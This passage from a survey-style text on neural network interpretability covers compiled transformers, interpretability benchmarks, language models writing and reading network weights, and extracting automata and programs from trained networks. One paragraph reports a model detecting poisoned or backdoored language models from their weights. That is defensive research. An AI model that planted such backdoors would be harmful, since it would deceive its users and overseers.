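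Compression did not always preserve the original computation. Lindner and colleagues compressed a compiled model that sorts numbers by counting, for each one, how many are no larger, and then moving it to the corresponding position. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but the similarity between its layers' outputs and the original's stayed at about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the difference came from the variable for the target position. The compiled model used a separate dimension for each possible position, while the compressed one seemed to store the position as a number in a single dimension.

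A programmer would probably say that the algorithm was the same and one variable had changed type. But the change meant that the compiler's annotations no longer described the model exactly, even though training could alter only one matrix and the loss penalised this sort of change.

### Programs with loops, and what training finds instead

Tracr can't compile loops, and it often stores functions of several variables as tables with an entry for every combination of values. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a language and compiler that avoid both problems. ALTA supports loops by applying the same layer repeatedly, and it can stop when a variable reaches a chosen value, but this makes the transformer less standard. It also replaces the tables with lists of rules that include only the relevant variables. One ALTA program, which translates commands such as "jump twice" into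 actions, has more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of variable values, but its MLP needs fewer than 2,000 neurons.

Another ALTA program works out whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Each position starts with its own digit, and each layer updates one position, moving left to right from the second. The position becomes 1 if its digit differs from the result on its left and 0 if they match. The string 1, 0, 1 becomes 1, 1, 1 after one layer and 1, 1, 0 after two. The final 0 means the number of ones is even. The same few rules work for a string of any length, given enough layers.

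When compiled, this program was right every time. Shaw and colleagues then trained several kinds of transformer on the same task in the normal way, using strings of up to 20 digits, and tested them on strings of 21 to 40 digits. The trained networks handled some of the longer strings but failed whenever a string had more ones than any string they had seen in training.

A different program would behave that way. It counts the ones in a single step and then looks up whether the count is odd. A network that learns this program from short strings has no entry for a count of 21. Shaw and colleagues suggest that training favoured the lookup program because it has fewer layers, even though it needs 31 rules and the looping program needs only seven.

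They got a similar result for the "jump twice" task. The compiled program solves every example but can need 512 layers. Trained networks with up to 256 layers in each of their two halves did badly on the difficult test sets, and adding layers didn't help. Compiling a program into a transformer shows that a transformer can run it, but is weak evidence that a trained one does. An interpretability researcher looking for the neat loop in one of these trained networks probably wouldn't have found it.

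### Using compiled networks to test interpretability methods

A serious test of a method needs many compiled networks. RASP is awkward to write, however, and few people know it. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, collected 121 RASP programs with their compiled weights, and tried to get language models to do the writing. GPT-4-turbo got 57 of 101 test programs right, against 96 per cent when it could use Python, so people had to write many of them by hand. (Researchers have since had language models write the weights themselves.)

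InterpBench tries to make the networks more realistic. Gupta and colleagues took 85 compiled programs, plus a simplified version of the Mary and John circuit from GPT-2, and trained new transformers to carry them out. The training uses a form of activation patching. Suppose a program has a variable that counts ones, and the researchers have assigned it to a particular head. They run the program on one input but replace the count with its value from a second input. They then run the network on the first input, replace the head's output with its output from the second, and train the network to match the altered program's answer.

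In an earlier version of this training, the assigned head could respond correctly to every swap while other heads, with no assigned variable, performed part of the computation. Gupta and colleagues addressed this by also swapping the outputs of the unassigned parts and penalising the network if its answer changed. Unassigned parts often affected the output under the old method but had little effect under the stricter one, which also produced weights distributed much like those of a normally trained network.

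The intended circuits are still an imperfect answer key. When Gupta and colleagues set the outputs of unassigned parts to zero instead of swapping them, some of those parts turned out to affect the model's output. They say this may mean the intended circuits aren't entirely accurate, though many researchers consider setting activations to zero an unreliable test.

InterpBench uses 16 of its networks to compare methods that search for circuits automatically. ACDC tests connections by intervening on them, while subnetwork probing uses gradients to learn which parts the network can do without. An earlier comparison, based partly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, found the two about equally good, but ACDC was clearly better on InterpBench. Edge attribution patching, a fast gradient-based approximation, did poorly, but a refined version did about as well as ACDC.

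Some of this ranking may be due to how Gupta and colleagues made the networks. They found that the gradients were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to 100% accuracy, and this would put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. The networks are also tiny, and each performs only one task.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, used compiled networks to calibrate a method before trying it on real language models. The method is meant to test whether two networks use the same algorithm without identifying the algorithm. They make variants of each network that should share its algorithm, then check whether a network's internal representations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. The score is close to 1 if there is no difference.

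For the calibration, they wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. With Gupta and colleagues' technique, they then made 100 more realistic networks from each program. All 600 were at least 96 per cent accurate, so it would have been hard to tell them apart by their answers alone. The method gave high scores to pairs of networks made from the same program. Different sorting programs scored 0.43 on average when compared with each other, and 0.01 when compared with the counting programs.

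Sun and Toneva then applied the method to the Mary and John task in GPT-2 and in Pythia, another family of language models. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies, which found that the families use different circuits for the task. This is only one task, but the method had already passed a test on networks with known programs.

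### Training a network to decompile other networks

A compiler can also produce training data for a decompiler. Baker (2023) notes in *Inverse Tracr* that a decompiler written by hand to reverse each of Tracr's rules would work only on Tracr's own output. A decompiler that learns from examples has at least some chance of working on other weights.

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of five to 12 lines and compiled each into a transformer. They then trained a separate transformer to read the compiled weights, one matrix at a time, and write out the program. On 1,000 new programs, 91 per cent of its outputs compiled, 26 per cent were identical to the original, and 73 per cent were functionally equivalent, meaning they gave the same outputs for the same inputs.

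Some of the equivalent programs differed from the original only in a detail. In one example, the original took the absolute value of a count, while the decompiled program replaced negative values with zero. The two lines were equivalent because a count is never negative.

The figure probably overstates the decompiler's ability a little, because random programs often do the same thing. In a sample of 10,000 from the training data, about 60 per cent gave the same outputs on 1,000 inputs as at least one other program. The programs were also not very readable. Thurnherr and Riesen say a person can take some minutes to work out what one does, even at this length.

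Baker also reported 73 per cent in an earlier attempt, but that was the share of individual tokens his decompiler predicted correctly, which is a much easier task. He counted a program as correct only if every token matched, and the decompiler got 0.3 to 0.4 per cent of programs right. It had most trouble where Tracr had merged several elementwise operations into one MLP, because the merging hid how many operations there had been, much as optimisation can hide a function in a binary.

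Neither result carries over easily to trained networks. Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiles, a ratio that would be infeasible for a large language model. It also learned from pairs of weights and source code. The forum post *Why I'm excited about meta-models for interpretability* observes that such models work only because the researchers compiled the training examples from source code. Nobody has a collection of trained language models paired with source code. Baker proposed moving towards realistic weights in stages, starting with compressed Tracr models and then using networks trained from scratch to imitate each layer of a compiled one, but all of these would still derive from RASP programs.

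### Are compiled networks too easy?

A method can succeed on compiled networks and still fail on trained ones, as the people who build compiled networks generally agree. Lindner and colleagues warn that a tool might do well only because Tracr puts each variable on its own coordinate, and they recommend treating success on such a test as a minimum requirement.

Lindner and colleagues reply that without known answers, nobody can tell a correct explanation from one that merely sounds right. They compare current practice to developing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar object. The experiments on SAEs with synthetic data support this argument, since Korznikov and colleagues could tell that their SAEs had missed most of the true directions only because they had chosen those directions themselves.

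This reply seems right, but it mainly gives a reason to take a method's failures seriously. Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that any method able to interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret Tracr's, which are simpler, and conclude that compiled models are suitable for testing methods but not for developing them. But a method might also fail because it relies on something that real models have and compiled ones lack, as Lindner and colleagues point out. SAEs, for instance, look for large numbers of features in superposition, and Gupta and colleagues left them out of their comparison because the InterpBench networks have too few features for a meaningful test.

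Even with more realistic weights, the networks in these collections will still differ from ordinary trained networks because each is based on a short program written by a person or a program generator. The tests can therefore measure how well a method finds such a program, but not whether a trained network contains one. To find that out, researchers have to examine trained networks, as Huang and colleagues do when they extract programs in D-RASP, a dialect of RASP, from small transformers that learned their tasks from data.

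## Networks written by language models and read back into code

Tracr needs a program in RASP before it can produce weights. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and two colleagues at MIT reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that a general-purpose language model can write weights from just a description of the task. They gave GPT-6 Astra the rules of some simple computer games, and in a single reply it wrote out the weights of networks that play them. They also showed it the weights of networks that had learned games through training, and it named the games. They call this weight-space programming, and say that Astra does it "natively" and well beyond what they would expect from humans.

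Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, objects that the post presents several techniques as one. Astra worked from raw numbers alone, with no tools, in only three of the experiments, on networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. In every experiment on a language model, it could use Python, and in the most publicised one it could also run the model.

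### A Breakout player with 815 weights

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to keep a ball bouncing against a wall of bricks. The networks play a miniature version on a 10 by 10 grid. Each of six input channels has a 1 in every cell that contains a certain kind of object and a 0 elsewhere, so the network receives 600 numbers. It has two hidden layers of 32 units and an output layer that gives a score for each of six actions. Including one bias per unit, the network has 600·32 + 32·32 + 32·6 + 70 = 20,486 weights.

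Astra could see the game's source code but couldn't run anything. Its network scored 517 points, against 25 for a network of the same shape that Takehi and colleagues trained for 500 million steps with PPO, a standard trial-and-error learning method. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the experiment three times in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) and got scores of 514, 550 and 307. They also had Astra write networks for two versions of Breakout they had invented, one mirrored and one upside down. These networks averaged 515, while the standard network scored almost nothing on the same versions, so Astra wasn't reproducing weights from its training data.

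The comparison with training is less impressive than it looks. Goworek and colleagues suspect that the PPO baseline was poorly tuned, since another group reports 679 points with a tuned version, though the scoring may differ. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, points out that the comparison lacks the obvious baseline of the same strategy written as ordinary code. The Turing Institute team provided something close to this by asking several models for a Python program as well as for weights. Astra's program scored 696, and its networks averaged 457. Claude Opus 5, which came out two months earlier, scored 580 with its program and only 31 with its network. So models could already devise a good strategy, and the new skill is translating it into weights. Maier likewise describes the process as designing a program and then compiling it.

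The grid makes this translation fairly easy. For example, a unit can compute the ball's column if the weight from each cell of the ball channel equals the cell's column number, because only one of those cells contains a 1. Subtracting the ball's previous column, computed the same way, gives 1 if the ball has moved right and −1 if it has moved left. Astra's network uses only six of the 32 units in its first layer. Two track the ball's direction, and four predict the column where it will land, allowing for bounces off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. The network ignores the bricks, and only 815 of its 20,486 weights are non-zero.

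### Back into Python

Goworek and colleagues then gave this network to two agents, one running Claude Opus 5.5 and one running Astra itself, and asked each for an equivalent Python program. The agents had the architecture and the game's source code, and could analyse the weights with Python, but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. Nothing enforced this, but another agent checked afterwards and found no breach. Opus 5.5 took about six minutes and Astra about four. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Across 1,000 games, each averaged 502.9 points, the same as the network.

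The two agents also agreed on what the units do, and their account matched the design Astra had described when it wrote the network. When the researchers withheld all information about the game in a further test, both agents still reproduced the network's outputs in every board situation and worked out that the inputs form a 10 by 10 grid.

Bad networks were just as easy to decompile. The same agents translated Breakout networks that three other models had written. Those networks scored 336, 14 and 1, and the decompiled programs also reproduced their flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol, which can't yet write a strong Breakout network, decompiled Astra's without a mistake.

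The weights themselves look quite different from trained ones:

| Who or what set the weights | Share in use | Median size | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 4% | 10 | 1,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6% | 30 | 108 |
| Training with PPO | nearly all | 0.08 | below 9 |

Large weights make units act like switches. With an activation function like tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, an input of 0.08 gives about 0.08, so the unit passes on a graded value. An input of 200 gives 1 to every decimal place a computer normally stores, so a programmer can replace such a unit with an `if` without changing its output. The units that choose the move in Astra's network have weights of 200 to 1,000 and always switch fully on or off, so the Python matches the network even on boards that could never occur in a game. Opus 5.5 used weights of 3 and −3 for these units, and rules translated from its network match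 it exactly only on boards that can occur.

*Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) draws a similar contrast for networks that answer science questions. In the paper, language models wrote plain-text files of facts and compiled them into weights. A reader can trace these weights back to the text, which isn't possible for weights set by gradient descent.

### Handwritten digits

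A few rules are enough to play Breakout well, but nobody has a short program for recognising handwritten digits. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognises them, with the same two hidden layers of 32 units, without giving it access to the images. Astra's three networks got 55.7, 47.2 and 46.0 per cent right. A trained network of the same shape gets 96.7 per cent, and comparing each image with the average image of each digit gets 82 per cent.

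Its design was sensible enough. The first layer detected strokes, bars and the insides of loops, and the second matched them against several imagined drawings of each digit. The networks recognised about 74 to 86 per cent of 0s and 1s, but only 17 to 23 per cent of 9s.

A language model writes much better weights when it gets feedback. Toumbourou (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, let Claude Fable 5.2 write code that sets all 5,994 weights of a small image network, see its errors on 10,000 training images, and try again up to 50 times. The rules forbade fitting and searching. Three runs reached 88 to 91 per cent accuracy. But in each run the model spent about half its steps measuring the training images, then rebuilt the classifier from the measurements. By then it was taking numbers from the data, as training does, as well as translating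 a program it already knew. Someone decompiling such a network could probably recover the stroke detectors, but would have to copy the measured numbers as they are.

### Patching a trained model

The MIT result that attracted the most attention concerns an ordinary trained language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, which often repeats the same lines until it reaches its output limit. Astra changed 0.016 per cent of the model's weights, and the model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. Maier notes that the edit removes an obstacle and adds no mathematical ability.

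Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains how Astra did this. It wrote four pairs of texts, one looping and one not, ran them through the model, and took the difference between the average residual streams as a direction *u* of length 1. In an MLP layer, each neuron has a column of weights *w* that it adds to the stream when active, and part of that column points along *u*. The edit changes that part:

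`w → w − α·(u·w)·u`

With α = 1, the neuron no longer pushes the model towards looping. Astra settled on α = 6 for 64 neurons in each of two layers, which turns a push of *a* into −5*a*.

Astra took about eight hours to choose the neurons and α by trial and error. Barry wrote the choice as a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, to find the smallest changes that push the model away from *u* by a set amount while it is looping and hardly at all while it is reasoning productively. A solver took about a minute each time, and the result roughly matched Astra's scores while changing an eighth as many weights. This version used Astra's direction *u*, but a direction that Barry found without a language model did nearly as well.

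*LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) argues that a competent human researcher would have done just what Astra did. Goedecke compares this to language models' ability to tweak compiled binaries, which is impressive, although the best way to change a program is still to edit the source and recompile it. The comparison seems apt, because the malware analyst who disabled a debugger check didn't need to understand the rest of the program, and Astra's edit doesn't depend on how Qwen does mathematics.

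Other tests of such edits also favour simpler methods. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (Yao, 2026) reports that fixed linear algebra formulas beat the published results of frontier models on parts of two benchmarks. One of those benchmarks, *WeightBench* (2026), found that models can write working control networks from scratch but aren't yet precise enough to patch faults without doing serious damage elsewhere.

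### Reading trained networks

The four trained game networks play Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway, and have 17,253 weights each. In the Turing Institute's replication, Astra and Opus 5.5 each named the right game in 12 of 12 tries without tools. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, both models' accuracy fell to chance, so their answers came from the weights.

A person can do this too. Goedecke used three lines of Python to measure the size of the weights leaving each grid cell and plotted the result as a heatmap. Breakout's paddle shows up as a line along the bottom and Pac-Man's corridors as a maze. The shapes appear because a cell that never contains anything gets no gradient in training, so its weights stay small. The prompt also labelled the channels by role, such as "agent" and "obstacles".

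*Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) reports that even a small open model correctly named three of the games. However, Goworek and colleagues found that over 33 tries per game, this model was right only 38 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent when the weights were shuffled.

To test whether Astra reads more than the layout, the researchers trained networks on three new games. One was Whac-A-Mole, which Astra named every time after finding the nine holes. An earlier network, with less training, had used only six of the holes, and Astra found those six. The agent has to whack a mole by choosing the "do nothing" action, but Astra wrongly described it as collecting the mole by stepping on it. In another game, the agent is an asteroid that tries to hit a spaceship while dodging its shots. Astra called this Frogger in all three runs and never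 identified the ship as the source of the shots. The third game is a shooter whose agent never leaves the middle row. In one of three runs, Astra inferred that "up" and "down" must do something other than move the agent, and correctly concluded that they fire.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found much the same with image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. Claude Opus 5.5, again without tools, identified two groups among one network's outputs, the vehicles and animals of the CIFAR-10 image collection. When Ahmed renumbered the outputs, Opus 5.5 found the groups in their new places but named the classes by their usual positions, so it labelled the automobile and truck outputs as deer and horse. Another network classified satellite photographs with 99.6 per cent accuracy. Opus 5.5 concluded that this network recognised animals, and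 because a "dark green" feature favoured the output for trees, it called that output "frog". By its own account, Opus 5.5 read the first and last layers closely and only sampled the middle. Ahmed ran most of these tests once.

Language models struggle to follow a calculation through a network's middle layers, even after training to do so. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) fine-tuned a language model to work out the outputs of transformers with about 2,000 weights, a task that amounts to running the network rather than decompiling it. When the model had to compute a whole MLP block in one pass, its accuracy stalled at 45 per cent, a score it could reach by ignoring the block's weights. It reached 99 per cent on whole transformers once it handled one matrix at a time and ordinary code did the rest.

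Goworek and colleagues also asked Astra to pick out tampered language models from their weights alone. It chose correctly in 10 of 10 runs for a model poisoned throughout training, 7 of 10 for one poisoned after training, and 23 of 32 for malicious add-ons to a model. It never found the trigger or described the malicious behaviour.

Astra did best on trained networks where researchers had already published a method. Using Python, it multiplied weight matrices, as Elhage and colleagues had done, to identify the heads that copy earlier text in three small language models. Maier reports that its lists matched the measured heads exactly.

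Nobody has yet turned a trained game network into a program that matches it exactly, as the two agents did with Astra's. The trained networks are slightly smaller than Astra's, so size isn't the obstacle. But the agents that decompiled Astra's network could analyse it with Python, while the models that read the trained ones had no tools and only had to name and describe a game. Goworek and colleagues don't report giving a trained network to the same agents. An agent decompiling one could no longer ignore 96 per cent of the weights or replace units with switches, and an exact program might be hardly shorter than the weights.

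## Extracting automata and rules from trained networks

Researchers have extracted exact, readable machines from trained networks since the early 1990s, but only from very small networks. Most of these were recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time. After each symbol, a recurrent network computes a new hidden state, which is a list of activations, using only the previous hidden state and the symbol. A finite automaton works the same way but has a fixed set of states. For example, an automaton that accepts strings with an even number of a's needs two states, "even" and "odd". Each `a` switches the state, each `b` leaves it unchanged, and the automaton accepts the string if the final state is "even".

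### Turning hidden states into an automaton

The hidden states of a trained network tend to form clusters. In *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Giles, Miller and colleagues treated these clusters as the states of an automaton. They had a program generate a random ten-state automaton and, without looking at it, trained networks on 1,000 strings that the automaton had labelled.

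They found the clusters by dividing each neuron's range into *q* equal intervals, which cuts the hidden-state space of a network with *N* neurons into *q*ᴺ boxes. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, give an example with two neurons and three intervals, which makes nine boxes. The method starts in the box that contains the initial hidden state, feeds in a 0 and a 1, records which boxes the network moves to, and repeats this from every new box. It reaches six of the nine. Merging the boxes that lead to the same outputs for all further inputs leaves the smallest equivalent automaton, which accepts strings without three 0s in a row.

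Giles and colleagues extracted the same ten-state automaton from two networks of different sizes and correctly guessed that it was the hidden automaton that defined the grammar. The networks misclassified a few of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, usually less than 1 per cent, while the automaton made no mistakes. That accuracy is useful to someone who wants the grammar, but a faithful decompiler would have reproduced the networks' mistakes.

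The result also depends on *q*. Omlin and Giles extracted several different automata from the same network, all of which classified every training string correctly. They recommend choosing the smallest. With 1,000 training strings, the smallest automata misclassified an average of 0.02 per cent of random strings of 1,000 symbols, compared with 4.4 per cent for the other automata and 4.6 per cent for the networks. But these error rates measure how well an automaton matches the original grammar, and are little help in judging which automaton best describes the network.

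In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen argues that the extracted states may be an illusion. Two states of an automaton are the same only if they lead to the same outputs for every future input, and hidden states that are close together don't always have to do so. In one example, a three-neuron network starts from a thousand hidden states within 0.01 of one another, and after 50 steps they have spread across the whole region the network can reach. Some boxes will contain points that later separate, however small the boxes are. Kolen accepts the method for people who only want an automaton and will throw the network away.

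The best reply is a theorem Casey proved in 1996. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (Ginn, Palmer and Hulden, 2026) summarises it as showing that if a recurrent network robustly learns a language some finite automaton can recognise, its hidden states must be organised to correspond to that automaton. Kolen's network takes no input, so it hasn't learned a language in this sense. But the theorem doesn't apply to networks that have learned their task imperfectly.

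Ginn and colleagues use clustering in the way Kolen allows. They trained recurrent networks to inflect words, such as "run" to "runs", with a penalty meant to make the hidden states behave more like an automaton's. The extracted machines inflected 86.5 per cent of Cebuano test words correctly, the same as a handmade machine, but 44 per cent of Ingrian ones, against 93 per cent for the handmade machine. Building a machine by hand can take an expert forty hours.

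*Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) uses clustering to obtain programs with proofs. The networks do arithmetic on a grid. At each step, they read one cell, write a symbol and move. After training on 25 worked additions of binary numbers with at most three digits, some networks added 5,000-digit numbers without a mistake, a task that can take 50 million steps. To extract an automaton, Papazov and colleagues link any two hidden states closer than a distance ε and treat each linked group as one state of the automaton. If the transitions contradict each other, they halve ε and start again.

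GPT-6 Astra wrote proofs that the extracted automata add and multiply correctly for numbers of any length. The proofs extend to the networks themselves only if no further input takes a network outside the extracted graph, an assumption that Papazov and colleagues could support only by sampling. They also show why testing can't settle the matter. The correct automaton for binary addition has 11 states, and they built one with 14 that matches it on all inputs of the training lengths but stops too early on some longer ones.

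### Methods that only query the network

Clustering requires access to the hidden states. Decompositional methods, which *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) describes, analyze the network in more detail. They write a rule for each hidden and output unit and then combine the rules. If a unit has three yes-or-no inputs, each with a weight of 3, and switches on when the total exceeds 5, its rule is "at least two of the three inputs are yes". These methods work only if units are close to fully on or off. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and learn rules from its outputs, while eclectic methods combine the two approaches.

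Vahed and Omlin (2004), in *A Machine Learning Method for Extracting Symbolic Knowledge from Recurrent Neural Networks*, inferred automata from a network's inputs and outputs alone instead of using clustering. They argued that clustering is computationally practical only with shortcuts, such as a limit on the number of clusters, and that the resulting automaton may not match the network even on the training set.

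The best-known algorithm for this is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. It uses membership queries, which test whether the network accepts a particular string, and equivalence queries, which test whether a proposed automaton is right. If the automaton is wrong, the reply must include a counterexample, a string on which the automaton and the network disagree.

Suppose a network's training strings contained at most two a's, and the goal was to accept strings with an even number of them. The network has learned to accept strings with either no a's or at least two. It gets every training string right, but it's wrong about `aaa`. L* would proceed like this:

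1. It runs the network on the empty string, `a` and `b`. The network accepts the first and third but rejects `a`, so `a` must lead to a second state.
2. It runs `aa` and `ab` to see where the second state leads. The network accepts `aa`, like the empty string, and rejects `ab`, like `a`. Every transition now leads to a known state, so L* proposes the two-state automaton for an even number of a's.
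3. The equivalence query returns the counterexample `aaa`, which the automaton rejects and the network accepts.
4. The automaton had treated `aa` and the empty string as the same state. Adding an `a` to each gives `aaa`, which the network accepts, and `a`, which it rejects. L* therefore adds a column to its observation table for what happens when another `a` follows.

The finished table looks like this:

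| String | Accepted? | Accepted with `a` added? | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no | no a's |
| `a` | no | yes | one `a` |
| `b` | yes | no | no a's |
| `aa` | yes | yes | two or more |
| `ab` | no | yes | one `a` |
| `aaa` | yes | yes | two or more |
| `aab` | yes | yes | two or more |

L* now proposes a three-state automaton that agrees with the network on every string, including the ones the network gets wrong. If the network had counted correctly, the first proposal would have been right after five membership queries.

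### Answering the equivalence query

Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network. Nobody can answer the equivalence query exactly, because there are infinitely many strings to compare. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) replaces the equivalence query with a comparison between L*'s automaton and a second, cruder automaton built from the network's hidden states.

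The crude automaton starts with all hidden states in a single region. The method explores both automata together, shortest strings first, and pairs each region with the state that L*'s automaton is in. If the network and L*'s automaton classify a string differently, that string is a counterexample. A conflict also arises when two strings lead to the same region but to different states of L*'s automaton. Some ending must then distinguish those states, so the method adds it to both strings and runs the network on them. If L*'s automaton misclassifies either extended string, that string is a counterexample. Otherwise, the region was too coarse, and the method splits it in two.

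Every counterexample is therefore a real disagreement with the network, but the method can miss disagreements. In the example above, the hidden state after `aa` might fall in the same region as the initial one. The method would then treat that region as explored, never try `aaa`, and accept the incorrect two-state automaton. To make this less likely, Weiss and colleagues divide the space much more finely at the first split.

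They tested the method on networks that had learned random automata over two or three letters. In 36 of 54 cases, it recovered exactly the language the network was meant to learn within the 30-second limit. Dividing every neuron's range in half, as in the earlier work, produced automata that often had more than 60,000 states and were still incomplete after 1,000 seconds.

Weiss and colleagues' extraction method found errors in networks that had perfect scores. They trained one network on about 44,600 strings to recognise balanced brackets. It classified all of them correctly, but the method found an unbalanced string that the network accepts. Another network recognised simple email addresses with 100 per cent accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that this network also accepts `25.net` and `5x.nem`, which have no @ sign. Random sampling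 found no such errors in 400 seconds.

The method failed on the email network, though. After three minutes, L* had produced an automaton with 134 states whose accuracy on the training set was close to random. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton describes the network's behavior. L* doesn't tolerate noise, so it adds states to account for every stray mistake the network makes.

### Extraction from transformers

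A transformer has no hidden state that it passes from one symbol to the next, so Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, used the activations just before the final matrix instead. A Moore machine is an automaton whose states can carry any labels, not just "accept" and "reject". Adriaensen and Maene trained one-layer transformers on seven simple languages, three times each, and recovered exactly the intended machine in all three runs for five of the languages.

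One of the other two was parity, the set of strings with an odd number of ones. The method recovered the correct two-state machine from two of the three transformers, in under a quarter of a second each. But on test strings of 100 symbols, the three transformers made their first mistake after 17 symbols on average. Towards the end of these strings, the extracted machines predicted the transformers' answers only about half the time. The search had compared the machines with the transformers on short strings, where the transformers were right.

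In another experiment, the language was strings containing only 1s, and the transformers saw only valid strings in training. The method extracted a one-state machine that gives the same answer whatever it reads. This machine matched the transformers perfectly, even though their answers for the last ten symbols of the test strings were all wrong. It showed that the transformers had not learned to tell valid strings from invalid ones.

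Da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, extract grammars that can describe nesting, and don't look inside the model at all. They answer the *i*-th equivalence query by testing random inputs, with a sample of

`n(i) = (1/ε)·(ln(1/δ) + i·ln 2)`

If no test finds a disagreement, the proposal is probably wrong on less than a fraction ε of such inputs, with a risk of at most δ that this conclusion is mistaken. With both set to 5 per cent, the first proposal needs only 74 tests. But the guarantee covers only the kind of input used in the tests.

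An earlier method recorded every string with unbalanced brackets as rejected, without running the model on it. The method extracts the correct two-rule grammar from a transformer trained on balanced brackets. But when da Silva and Yovine ran the same transformer on unbalanced strings, it accepted them in 9,535 of 12,001 queries.

### Is the automaton a decompilation?

An automaton that agrees with a network on every string is a decompilation by the standard used for software. L* always proposes the smallest automaton that fits the observations so far, so it includes a state only when some input requires it. Weiss and colleagues point out that any complexity in the result therefore comes from the network, not from a badly chosen partition.

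L* works only from the answers to its queries, whereas a decompiler reads the instructions, which cover all inputs. On the Jane Street puzzle, L* would almost certainly have received only 0s and proposed a one-state automaton that always returns 0. That automaton would be right for nearly every text but would fail to do the only thing the network was built to do.

An automaton also doesn't show which mechanism a network uses. The two parity programs that Shaw and colleagues described, the loop and the lookup table, fit the same two-state automaton on short strings. Predicting how the network will fail on longer strings requires knowing which program it runs.

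The second answer seems right for most transformers. Adriaensen and Maene acknowledge that nothing in a transformer corresponds to an automaton's individual transitions, since each position computes its state from all the earlier symbols at once. L* produces something more like a compatible replacement that a programmer writes after watching a program run. The first answer is stronger for recurrent networks, because Casey's theorem links the automaton's states to the network's, at least when the network has learned the language robustly.

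A transformer that writes out intermediate steps is closer to a recurrent network, because it can pass a state forward in the text. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports that different sets of neurons in such a model represent different states of an automaton. Queries alone can't provide this kind of evidence about mechanism. The model still struggled with sequences much longer than those it was trained on.

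### Why language outgrows small automata

A finite automaton's only memory is its current state. To match brackets nested up to eight deep, it needs a different state for each depth, so no finite automaton can match brackets nested to unlimited depth. When Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from their bracket networks, L* typically learned one more level of nesting from each counterexample. English also nests clauses, as in "the letter that the lawyer whom the judge hired wrote". Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, note that recurrent networks can learn languages that no finite automaton can match.

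In practice, remembering content may be a bigger obstacle than nesting, because it takes many more states and people rarely nest more than a few levels deep. Suppose a text introduces ten people by first name and surname, and each could have any of ten surnames. Any of the first names might come up again, and the right surname has to follow, so the automaton needs a separate state for every combination of surnames, or ten billion states. L* would also have to try every possible next token from each state, which means 50,000 transitions per state for a vocabulary of that size. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) presents a method that can handle very large alphabets, which addresses only part of the problem.

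The two attention heads that completed "Ada" with "Byron" can handle all ten billion combinations with the same weights because they retrieve the surname from earlier in the text. A short program that can do the same doesn't need a separate state for everything the text might have contained.

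## Extracting programs from trained transformers

Researchers have tried two ways of extracting such programs from trained transformers. Some restrict the architecture so that the trained model translates directly into code. Others train ordinary transformers and decompile them afterwards. The step from automaton to program is easiest to see in a system for recurrent networks.

### From hidden states to Python

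*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao et al., 2024) presents MIPS, a method that looks for the smallest recurrent network that learns a task perfectly. MIPS rewrites the network's weights in a simpler, equivalent form, clusters the hidden states, and looks for a pattern in the clusters' positions. Suppose a neuron takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. All the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the neuron probably stores the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5, multiplied by 1.5 and shifted by 0.2. Once MIPS has turned every hidden state into integers or bits, it searches for short formulas that give the next state and the output, and puts them in a Python loop.

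For a network that adds two binary numbers, starting from the last digit, it produced a program equivalent to this one, but with single letters as variable names:

```python
def add(first, second):
    carry = 0
    answer = []
    for p, q in zip(first, second):
        digit, carry = p ^ q ^ carry, int(p + q + carry > 1)
        answer.append(digit)
    return answer
```

The symbol `^` gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, so the loop writes down a digit and carries a 1, as in school addition. The network's hidden states had formed four clusters, one for each combination of digit and carry.

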